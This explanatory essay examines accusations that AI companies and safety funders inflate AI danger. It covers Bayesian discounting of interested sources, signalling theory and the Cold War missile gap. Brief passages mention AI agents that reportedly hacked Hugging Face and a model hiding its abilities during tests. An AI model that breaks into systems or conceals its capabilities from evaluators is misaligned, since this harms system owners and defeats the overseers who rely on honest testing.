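# Funding incentives and threat inflation in AI risk research, and how to audit danger claims

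## The accusation and who pays for research on AI danger

Researchers who study AI danger test whether AI systems can do serious harm or help others do it. They might check whether a chatbot can coach a novice through growing a pathogen, or whether an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) can break into a computer network. A published result that a system can do such a thing is called a dangerous-capability finding. Many of these findings come from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others come from non-profits, universities, security firms and government institutes. Many of these bodies are interested parties, meaning they gain or lose money, power or standing depending on whether people believe the findings.

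Critics accuse AI companies of threat inflation, creating more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. The dispute gained wide public attention in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI declared their own best models dangerous and called for regulation and independent tests before release. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), outside experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before planned stock-market listings. President Donald Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

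### How researchers arrive at a finding of danger

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred virology questions or a collection of programs with known security holes. In red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get harmful help from a model and record how far they got. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with an AI system to people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. The uplift is how much better the first group does. A company that releases a new model usually collects these results in a safety report (a "system card" or "model card"), along with its conclusion about whether release is safe.

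Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires choices at nearly every step. No laboratory will let volunteers build a weapon to see whether they can, so testers choose substitute tasks, and success at these may not mean success at the real thing. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few benchmark designers check this. It cites an analysis showing that a perfect score on several major benchmarks was possible without solving a single task, usually through flaws in the scoring. Test answers also leak into training data, so a model may be repeating answers from that data when it seems to be reasoning. Both errors make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Testers who write poor instructions, or who give the model too little time or too few tools, make the opposite error and will miss abilities that a patient criminal would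 find.

The set-up of a test can change its result substantially. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fully exploited a mock-up of the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, but in 4.4% after the testers removed two particular bugs. In an uplift study, the designers decide whether to recruit novices or trained biologists, how many weeks to give them, and what the comparison group may use. People must then decide how much uplift counts as dangerous and how to word the headline. If an AI system raises the share of novices who complete a laboratory task from 5% to 10%, a press officer can accurately write either that the system doubles their chance of success or that nine in ten still fail with its help.

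### Four versions of the charge

Warnings about AI's dangers may also work as advertising. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies with record valuations must appear to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He thinks the warnings have this effect "intentional or not", and adds that the risks can still be real. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar point in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writing that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their products to attract investors. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticizes the industry's claims more broadly. She says in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026)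 that by "AI", companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

Fear rarely sells products, which is a problem for the charge that AI companies warn of danger as a form of advertising. One reader of *Against Credulous AI Hype* replied that firms selling to other businesses do not normally announce that their product might be extremely dangerous, or publish long documents admitting errors that outsiders could hardly have found. The nuclear power industry always played down its risks, even though it had a real catastrophe to point to. The advertising charge therefore also has to assume that investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", and that their money matters more to the company than the reaction of customers and lawmakers who take it only as a warning. That may well be true of a company that depends on outside capital. It is much less obvious for one that depends on cautious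 corporate clients, and the same company can depend on both.

Bender's main complaint, however, is that talk of distant danger distracts from present harm. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes companies telling the public to "look over here" and ignore "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point to the Associated Press. She said that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people, and that talk of extinction makes this a lower priority.

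The fullest history of the distraction charge is Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco executives responded to the evidence against cigarettes in 1953 by calling for more research, whereas AI executives, on his account, point to future threats. He notes that a US government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 left societal collapse off their lists of AI risks. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's extinction warning and praising voluntary rules. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the industry changed officials' minds. ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it gave officials a separate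 reason to reconsider what AI might become. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

A third group of critics says that warnings lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated firms, here by shutting out competitors. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the AI debate to the campaign for Prohibition, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In his account, "Baptists" sincerely want the rules, "Bootleggers" profit from them, and the Bootleggers win. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he also held the company "principally responsible"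 for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, since the company agreed with the administration on many things. For the charge to hold, the rules Anthropic supports must burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic, which depends on the wording of each bill rather than the company's tone.

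Sacks also made the remaining version of the accusation, that non-profits and researchers need alarm to keep their grants and careers. He blames American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and relies on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt. She traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a few donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. As evidence that the money changed opinion, Sacks cites a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The poll cannot establish that the grants caused this gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

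Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reason for doubt when he pointed out that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears these donors paid to spread. This also counts against the distraction charge, since the public has evidently not lost sight of present harms.

In September 2026 the American blogger Kevin Bass alleged in a post that the same circle of people helps to raise the alarm and then receives the budgets, the authority and the right to judge that follow from it. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun shared the post with his own followers, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026). By then the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported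 that critics called this attack a distraction from growing public concern.

People often run these versions together, but two of them imply different outcomes. Alarm meant to distract should leave the companies with weak or voluntary rules, while alarm meant to capture the regulator should bring rules strict enough to hurt a smaller rival. A company could want both, with strict rules on remote dangers that its safety staff already study and none on copyright or electricity use, but anyone who claims this has to show it from the company's positions on particular laws.

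### What "inflated" can mean

In its plainest form, the accusation is that the speaker is lying and does not believe the warning. Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of this. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, Jim VandeHei (2026) asked him whether he was comfortable seeing the word "lying" in print, and he said he was. Sharka thinks that the technology has reached a plateau, that laboratories train the frightening behaviour into their models, and that talk of doom props up valuations. His evidence is his own experience of building such systems, which he calls "digital books" that do what people tell them. That description poorly fits the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, over several days in July 2026. The two companies answer that their fears come from private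 tests of models Sharka has never seen, but outsiders cannot check those tests either.

Motivated reasoning can lead people to exaggerate danger without lying. Ng describes how a researcher might say something mild about danger, get attention or praise, say something stronger, and then feel bound to stay consistent with it. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at a non-profit devoted to AI risk, made an early version of this argument in 2019. She argued that social and financial pressures were biasing forecasts towards an early arrival of human-level AI, and she called the result a scam. Some readers objected that "scam" suggests fraud, when she was mostly describing sincere people with a bias. She replied that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the man running it knows what he is doing. A harder objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures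 towards *late* forecasts, since many academics feared looking foolish if the excitement collapsed. Because the argument from motives works equally well in both directions, it can't be used to show which forecast is wrong.

Inflation can also come from selective publication. Every published result may be true, but if dull results go unpublished, readers might see five alarming tests and never learn of the forty that found nothing. They could not detect this from any single paper. There is some evidence that companies publish unflattering results. When Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on a test of handling long documents, Anthropic published the score "for scientific honesty". The company also said it was phasing the test out because its design did not match real use. That may be a good reason, but a company could also use it to justify dropping a test whose results were inconvenient.

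Finally, an accurate and complete result can still be presented to the public in an alarming way, as with the doubled chance of success that still leaves nine in ten failing. Researchers call this spin when a summary or announcement makes the results look stronger than the study's data show. Often someone other than the person who ran the test is responsible.

Much of the public argument goes wrong because the two sides mean different things by the accusation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." If he is right, they are not lying, but sincere people can still exaggerate a danger through bias, selection and framing.

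### Who pays, and what they want to hear

Among funders with published figures, philanthropy has grown fastest. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given away about $7 billion for all causes, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training for newcomers to the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. For 2026 it expects more than $1 billion, roughly the total Weiss-Blatt had counted across all the donors and years she covered. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), is getting $160 million. Grant officers have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory,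 and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Coefficient Giving sells no AI product, so alarm does not raise its profits, but its reputation is at stake. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that its early bets on AI safety now "look quite prescient", and they would look less so if the danger faded. The head of its AI grants says her team's work is urgent because transformative AI may be only a few years away, and a grantee can guess which findings will please. This is a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary gain could sway a judgement meant to serve another purpose, but it is not evidence that any judgement was swayed.

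The next wave of philanthropic money is tied to the AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would amount to nearly $40 billion annually. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for much of the money, though Berger says the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The other expected channel is the OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI co-founder runs a programme there on "AI resilience". Non-profits that hope for this money gain if the companies prosper, so they would benefit from a finding that makes a model sound formidable but lose out if a finding persuaded a government to stop the model's sale.

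*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, says that Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. It also says that an Anthropic researcher advises on the rating method. An investor in Anthropic has reason to want it rated well and its rivals rated poorly. SaferAI has still issued downgrades, and the article criticizes disclosure rather than the ratings.

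The companies pay their own staff to test their models, and their interests are more divided than any other funder's. Results that make a model look powerful help them with investors, but can also frighten customers, delay a release or bring in a regulator. A safety team may therefore also feel pressure to find that a model falls just short of dangerous.

Governments pay for public testing institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to which companies submit models voluntarily. A testing institute has more work when models are dangerous. The politicians who oversee it may prefer that it find less danger, because AI investment has driven much of recent American growth and the Trump administration has shown little interest in regulation. Berger says that such institutes have struggled to keep staff, although he runs a philanthropy that funds the alternative to them.

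Security firms sell protection, so fear brings them customers. But a firm may also want to play down a particular danger. AISLE, which sells an automated system for finding software flaws, reported that much smaller models could spot many of the bugs Anthropic had publicised. One reader of *Against Credulous AI Hype* pointed out that AISLE's business depends on the surrounding system mattering more than the frontier model. Another defended the firm by citing its record of finding real flaws.

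The most vocal accusers also have a stake in the debate. Sharka offers companies an alternative to the American models. Sacks and Andreessen invest in technology firms that regulation might burden, and Ng openly declares that he is "strongly pro open source". On the other side, Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) noted that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it.

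## What incentives predict, and how far to discount an interested report

Many of the accusers are interested parties too, so a rule that rejected every claim by an interested party would reject their accusations along with the warnings. The accusers usually argue that the company gains from alarm, so its report is biased and therefore false.

### From a motive to a falsehood

To show that a company gains from alarm, a critic has to weigh the benefits to the company against the harms for each particular finding. A company may benefit from announcing that its model is very good at hacking but be hurt by announcing that the same model lies to its users.

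Even when a reporter clearly gains from raising an alarm, that gain does not establish bias. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter on threat inflation for the Cato Institute, blames self-interest for most American exaggeration of foreign dangers. Yet he concedes that people often resist their incentives, which only "create general tendencies". Since a general tendency doesn't establish what any one reporter did, a critic needs evidence about that reporter's conduct, such as a gap between the announcement and the data, or a series of earlier warnings about dangers that never materialized.

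The weakest step is the one from "biased" to "false". Logicians call it a circumstantial ad hominem, which tries to answer a claim by alleging a selfish motive for it. Textbooks typically class this as a fallacy on the grounds that motives are irrelevant to the merits of a position. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* disputes that view.

 

The statistician John Cook writes in *Bad logic, but good statistics* (2011) that a statement from an unreliable source is more likely to be false, but not necessarily false. A smoke detector that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but its ringing doesn't show that the house is safe. Someone who stops trusting a report should return to what they believed before hearing it. They should think the danger less likely than they did before the report only if they believe the reporter raises the alarm more often when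 the danger is absent than when it is real.

### What an alarm is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, gives the size of the discount. Hahn, Harris and Corner recommend this approach in *Argument Content and Argument Source* because traditional ways of judging arguments do not account for the reliability of the source. The rates in the following example are invented.

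If 200 of 1,000 new AI systems can do serious harm, the prior probability that any one of them is dangerous is 20%. A disinterested laboratory might raise the alarm on 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones. That would make 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so an alarm from this laboratory would increase the probability to 69%. An interested reporter might raise the alarm on 98% of the dangerous systems and 60% of the harmless ones. That would make 196 true alarms and 480 false ones, so its alarm would increase the probability only to 29%.

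The likelihood ratio makes this calculation quicker. It is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 9 for the disinterested alarm (90 divided by 10) and about 1.63 for the interested one (98 divided by 60). A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds. If the disinterested laboratory then tests the system itself and confirms the interested reporter's alarm, the odds become 0.25 × 1.63 × 9, or about 3.7, and belief rises to 79%, mostly because of the laboratory's result.

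Now suppose that each reporter must either raise the alarm or deny the danger. A denial from the disinterested laboratory lowers belief in the danger to 2.7%, while one from the interested reporter lowers it to 1.2%, because the interested reporter would almost never deny a real danger. This is why a statement against interest, a report that harms the party making it, deserves extra weight.

How far to discount the alarm depends mainly on how often the interested reporter raises false ones:

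| False alarms by the interested reporter | Belief after its alarm | Belief after its denial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 29% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 21% | 4.8% |

At 98%, the reporter would raise the alarm equally often whether or not the danger was real, so belief would stay at 20% whether it raised the alarm or denied the danger.

The denial's weight depends on a different assumption, that the reporter misses or hides only 2% of real dangers. An AI company that wants to impress investors but also to release its model on time might hide more. If it denied 10% of real dangers, its alarm would still raise belief to 27%, but its denial would lower belief only to 5.9%, making it weaker evidence than the laboratory's denial. So a reassuring report from an AI company is a statement against interest only if the company stood to gain from alarm on that point. The results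 also depend on the prior. At the 2% rate, the interested alarm takes someone who started at 5% to about 8%, and someone who started at 50% to 62%. Anyone who applies the discount to an actual claim should try a range of rates and priors.

Repetition can make a weak alarm look strong. If ten interested reporters each reached their conclusions separately, their agreement would raise belief in the danger from 20% to 97%. But if one funder pays for all of them and would like to hear of danger, the second reporter is likely to go along with the first even when the alarm is false. If the second repeats a false alarm 90% of the time and a true one 99% of the time, its agreement raises belief only from 29%, the level after the first report, to 31%. Friedman describes defence contractors doing something similar when they sponsor studies by "nominally independent analysts". A second study with the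 same funder can still add evidence. How much it adds depends on whether the second team could have contradicted the first without being penalised, and whether it collected its own data.

### When a statement is worth believing

The example uses fixed rates, but real reporters choose what to say and know that their audience will discount it. Economists have worked out that the outcome then depends on whether anyone can check the statement and what the reporter gives up by making it.

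Cheap talk is a statement that is free to make and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that when an informed sender and the receiver who acts on the message want different things, the sender can credibly convey only which broad range the truth lies in. A formula in Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Lecture 4* (2024), lets us work out a small case. Suppose the true danger of an AI system is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the public wants to respond in proportion. The company always wants a response 0.1 stronger than the public would choose if it knew the truth. If the public believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to every one, so the public cannot believe them.

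The company can still credibly send two vague messages. It calls the danger "low" when it is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the public responds at the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3 the company wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The word "high" covers seven-tenths of all cases, including some mild ones, and a sensible public allows for this. Once the company's bias reaches 0.25, the two words carry no information. The same happens if a company wants the greatest possible alarm whatever the truth. Wolitzky adds that a sender biased upwards can naturally be believed when it "confesses" to the lowest possible value, which is again a statement against interest.

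But when others can check the facts, self-interest can favor full disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number, even though he is greedy and has no competitor. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't easily verify.

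Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data, provided that communication is free and the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. He also showed that when the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are worse. For a company that wants to cause alarm, the most favourable facts are its most frightening test results. If it publishes five results out of forty, the public should assume that the other thirty-five are less frightening.

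A statement that nobody can check may still be credible if it is costly to make. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a costly signal works when its cost is likely to deter a bluffer but not a sincere person. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts these signals by when the sender bears the cost. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands because the company suffers if it backs down. Testing facilities are a sunk cost, continuing verification is paid for in instalments, and money spent on making models easier to interpret is a cost the company may later recover. Delaying a model that wasn't ready to sell anyway is weak evidence of sincerity, because the delay costs the company little and a bluffer could easily do the same.

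A danger warning can hurt the laboratory that issues it by alerting competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that holds checkable evidence of a hazard and a rival that may respond to a warning by speeding up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most from this and stay silent more often, so the problem in this model is too few warnings from the most advanced companies. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, it will accept this loss only when warning reduces that risk on balance. If it also receives outside rewards, it may warn even when the rival's response adds more risk than the warning removes. Ding assumes that a laboratory can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so the model can't be used to judge whether a particular warning is exaggerated.

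Anthropic's April 2026 announcement combined checkable disclosure, cheap talk and a costly signal. Anthropic said its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model, started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws, and withheld details of those not yet patched. OpenAI's chief executive called this "fear-based marketing". Software maintainers who received the details could check the claims. For everyone else, the claims about unpatched flaws were closer to cheap talk, although restricting the model carried some cost.

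The public also cannot assume the worst when a company withholds the details of a flaw. Sceptical buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models infer the worst from silence because disclosure would cost the seller nothing. Publishing an unpatched flaw, however, would help attackers, so an honest company and an exaggerating one would both withhold the details. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. A company that promises to publish the details after the repairs moves towards the checkable end, because outsiders will eventually be able to catch any exaggeration, though it moves much less if the promise has no date.

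### Signs of inflation in the claim itself

Chaim Kaufmann, a scholar of international relations, looked for exaggeration in what officials claimed. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) he examined the American case for invading Iraq and proposed four signs of threat inflation:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case claims on a whole range of questions that have little to do with one another;
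- double standards that favour evidence for the worst case;
- circular reasoning.

He found all four in the Bush administration's claims. For example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the alleged weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Some of these signs transfer to AI better than others. Worst-case claims about unrelated questions are suspicious because the truth is unlikely to be at its worst on all of them. But an AI model's skills at biology, hacking and persuasion may well improve together, since they draw on the same general abilities, so alarming results in all three are less suspicious than a similar set of claims about Iraq would be. Double standards are easier to spot. A company might publish an alarming result after one trial but rerun a test with a reassuring result until the result changes. Testers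 would be reasoning in a circle if they took a model's harmless answers as proof that it was hiding its abilities, and then cited the hiding as proof that it was dangerous.

Sceptics can also reason in circles. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe how people judge a claim by its source and a source by its claims. This is reasonable up to a point, but a critic who distrusts a company because it issues warnings, and then rejects the warnings because the company is untrustworthy, has counted the same doubt twice.

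Kaufmann also shows how a source who seems independent can make a weak case persuasive. The analyst Kenneth Pollack argued in a book that Hussein was exceptionally reckless, and persuaded many moderates and liberals who did not trust the administration. At least ten members of Congress cited him. Kaufmann examined the seven decisions Pollack mainly relied on and found that none strongly supported his view.

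### Why alarm can win the argument

Kaufmann thought the administration prevailed partly because it controlled the intelligence and could publish the parts that suited it. Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in his exchange with Kaufmann, *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). Friedman looks for a more general cause in how policies distribute costs and benefits. High military spending helps the armed services, contractors and certain towns a great deal, and costs each taxpayer a little. The beneficiaries therefore have good reason to hire experts and make their case, while hardly any taxpayer has reason to spend time refuting it. Information about foreign threats is also expensive and often secret, so most of it comes from governments or analysts tied to them, as in the missile gap scare of the late 1950s.

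People can inflate a threat without lying. Friedman's example is someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies but leaving out the probability. Defence analysts do much the same when they write about how to fight a threat and never ask how large it is. Friedman attributes this to funding and ambition, but also to self-selection, because people who choose to study weapons tend to believe weapons are useful. He argues for military restraint in the chapter, so he has a preferred conclusion too.

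In Friedman's theory, governments tend to overreact to a threat when a few groups gain most of the benefits of a response and the costs are spread thinly. They may do little when a few groups would bear most of the costs and the benefits are spread thinly. When both are concentrated, he expects a fight and a more balanced response. Strict AI regulation looks like this last case, because investors and rival companies would bear heavy costs and can afford to argue back. Public spending on defences against AI-assisted hacking looks more like military spending, since security firms would gain a lot and taxpayers would each pay a little. If Friedman is right, exaggeration should go unchallenged more often in budget requests than in debates over regulation.

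Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties does not generally bring out all the relevant facts if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, one of the conditions for success is that, whatever the truth turns out to be, some party who can prove it wants it known. An investor who opposes AI regulation may want to show that an unreleased model is harmless, but cannot test it.

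### A true alarm from someone who profits

Suppose a security firm sells a defence against an attack on AI systems, discovers that the attack works, and says so. Friedman's theory explains why the firm spoke up, but it would also have predicted an alarm if the attack had barely worked, so it gives little help in deciding whether this alarm is true. Friedman also calls defence contractors "too obviously biased to make compelling Cassandras". In the Greek story, Cassandra was right and nobody believed her, and the same could happen to this firm.

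Kaufmann's signs are a better guide because they concern the claim and its evidence. If the firm describes one attack, says how often it succeeded and reports the failures, it shows none of the last three signs. The test against expert opinion could still make a true warning look inflated, since disinterested experts may consider a new attack implausible simply because they have not seen it yet. Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation by what disinterested analysis would justify, so a firm that guessed at the danger and argued for it badly could inflate the threat and still be right.

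With the rates used earlier, the firm's announcement raises belief that the attack works from 20% to 29%. That is too little to justify buying the firm's product, but it may be enough to justify paying for a disinterested test. Belief would rise to 79% if the test confirmed the attack and fall to about 4% if it did not. Someone who ignores all interested parties would stay at 20% and might never order the test. Once outsiders have reproduced the attack, the firm's motive is almost irrelevant to whether it works. The motive still matters when judging what the firm left out, since it had little reason to publicise attacks that its customers need not fear.

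## How the missile gap was made and how it was disproved

The missile gap was a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range nuclear missiles that alarmed Americans between 1957 and 1961. The US Air Force supplied much of the intelligence behind the alarm and could expect a bigger budget if people believed the Soviets were ahead, so the episode resembles what critics now accuse AI companies of doing. The government has since declassified many of the forecasts, so historians can compare them with the number of missiles the Soviets had.

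### From bombers to missiles

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American officers counted 28 Bison bombers flying past. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets owned about twice as many as they displayed, and used the factory's floor space to calculate how quickly it could build more. In 1956 the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach America. At the JFK Library's panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said the Soviets had flown in a long loop so that the same planes passed more than once. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote a history of American nuclear strategy, notes that nobody has confirmed this.

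Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found a better check in the Bisons' tail numbers. The Air Force believed that the factory built the bombers in batches of ten, but the tail numbers in photographs ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34. This suggested batches of five and about half the forecast output. The Air Force answered that the sample was too small. Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA papers and commentary.

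The quarrel ended after August 1957, when the Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts could now drop the figure of 500 bombers without changing their view of Soviet aims, because Moscow seemed to have chosen missiles instead. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence kept the number and applied it to missiles. The number depended heavily on an assumption about Soviet intentions. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy everything analysts assumed they wanted to destroy.

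President Eisenhower had asked a committee to study early warning and civil defence, and in November 1957 it delivered the secret Gaither Report. The report warned of a coming "year of maximum danger", when a surprise missile attack could destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not strike back in strength. Newspapers soon reported on it. Kaplan writes that the committee had no way of knowing how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

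### Who predicted 500 missiles, and for when

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957 the CIA forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs for 1960 and the Air Force forecast 500. But the declassified estimate from that December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), has both numbers in a single joint forecast. Analysts from the CIA, the armed services and the State Department agreed that the Soviets would probably have their first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, which means between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The Army and the Joint Staff dissented on technical points, but the Air Force and the CIA both accepted the numbers. Some intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, thought the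 number might reach 1,000, but that was never the official forecast.

The joint figures also had much less evidence behind them than they appeared to. The analysts wrote that they had chosen 500 "arbitrarily" and had no evidence that the Soviets were planning such a programme. They wanted to know whether Soviet industry could manage it. In 1958 the agencies moved the date for reaching 500 to 1961 or 1962, and explained in a footnote in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* that the numbers measured capacity, not probable stockpiles. CIA (1959) analysts again used 100 and 500 as yardsticks because they lacked evidence about Soviet intentions.

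The table below compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The figures from 1960 onwards come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, the CIA's history of the affair by Parkinson and Potter.

| Date | Joint forecast of December 1957 | Joint forecast of February 1960 | Air Force forecast of February 1960 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 100 to 500 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
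| Mid-1961 | 100 to 500 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 500 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | none given | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The Arms Control Association counts two missiles deployed at the end of 1960, while the CIA counted four launchers. The forecasts were far too high by either count.

### The evidence against a gap

By the summer of 1958 the CIA knew of only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency must be missing some. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable, so he argued that a country about to field 100 of them must have run more than six. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles by mistake.

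Lanphier's company stood to sell more missiles if the Soviets had a large force, but his reasoning was sound. Either the count of tests or the forecast had to be wrong. Over the following months Dulles's staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong. In August 1959 a panel of scientists, officers and missile-company executives confirmed that the Soviets were testing slowly. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests by that July, and there had been 15. It judged the Soviet programme "deliberate", which ended the agencies' belief in a crash effort.

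Early in 1960 Dulles had the agencies look for actual launch sites. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst, describes the study group, which included Army, Navy and Air Force officers. In April the group reported that the only operational ICBM site was Tyuratam, the main test range, and its chairman briefed Dulles. Parkinson and Potter write that, of about 95 suspected locations, the group classed one as confirmed, none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites but had at first kept the supporting data from the other agencies. CIA analysts also calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them.

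Dulles therefore knew in April 1960 that a thorough search had found no missiles in the field, but he could not be sure there were none. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and one of the four "possible" sites, Plesetsk, did turn out to have ICBMs. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph Plesetsk, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

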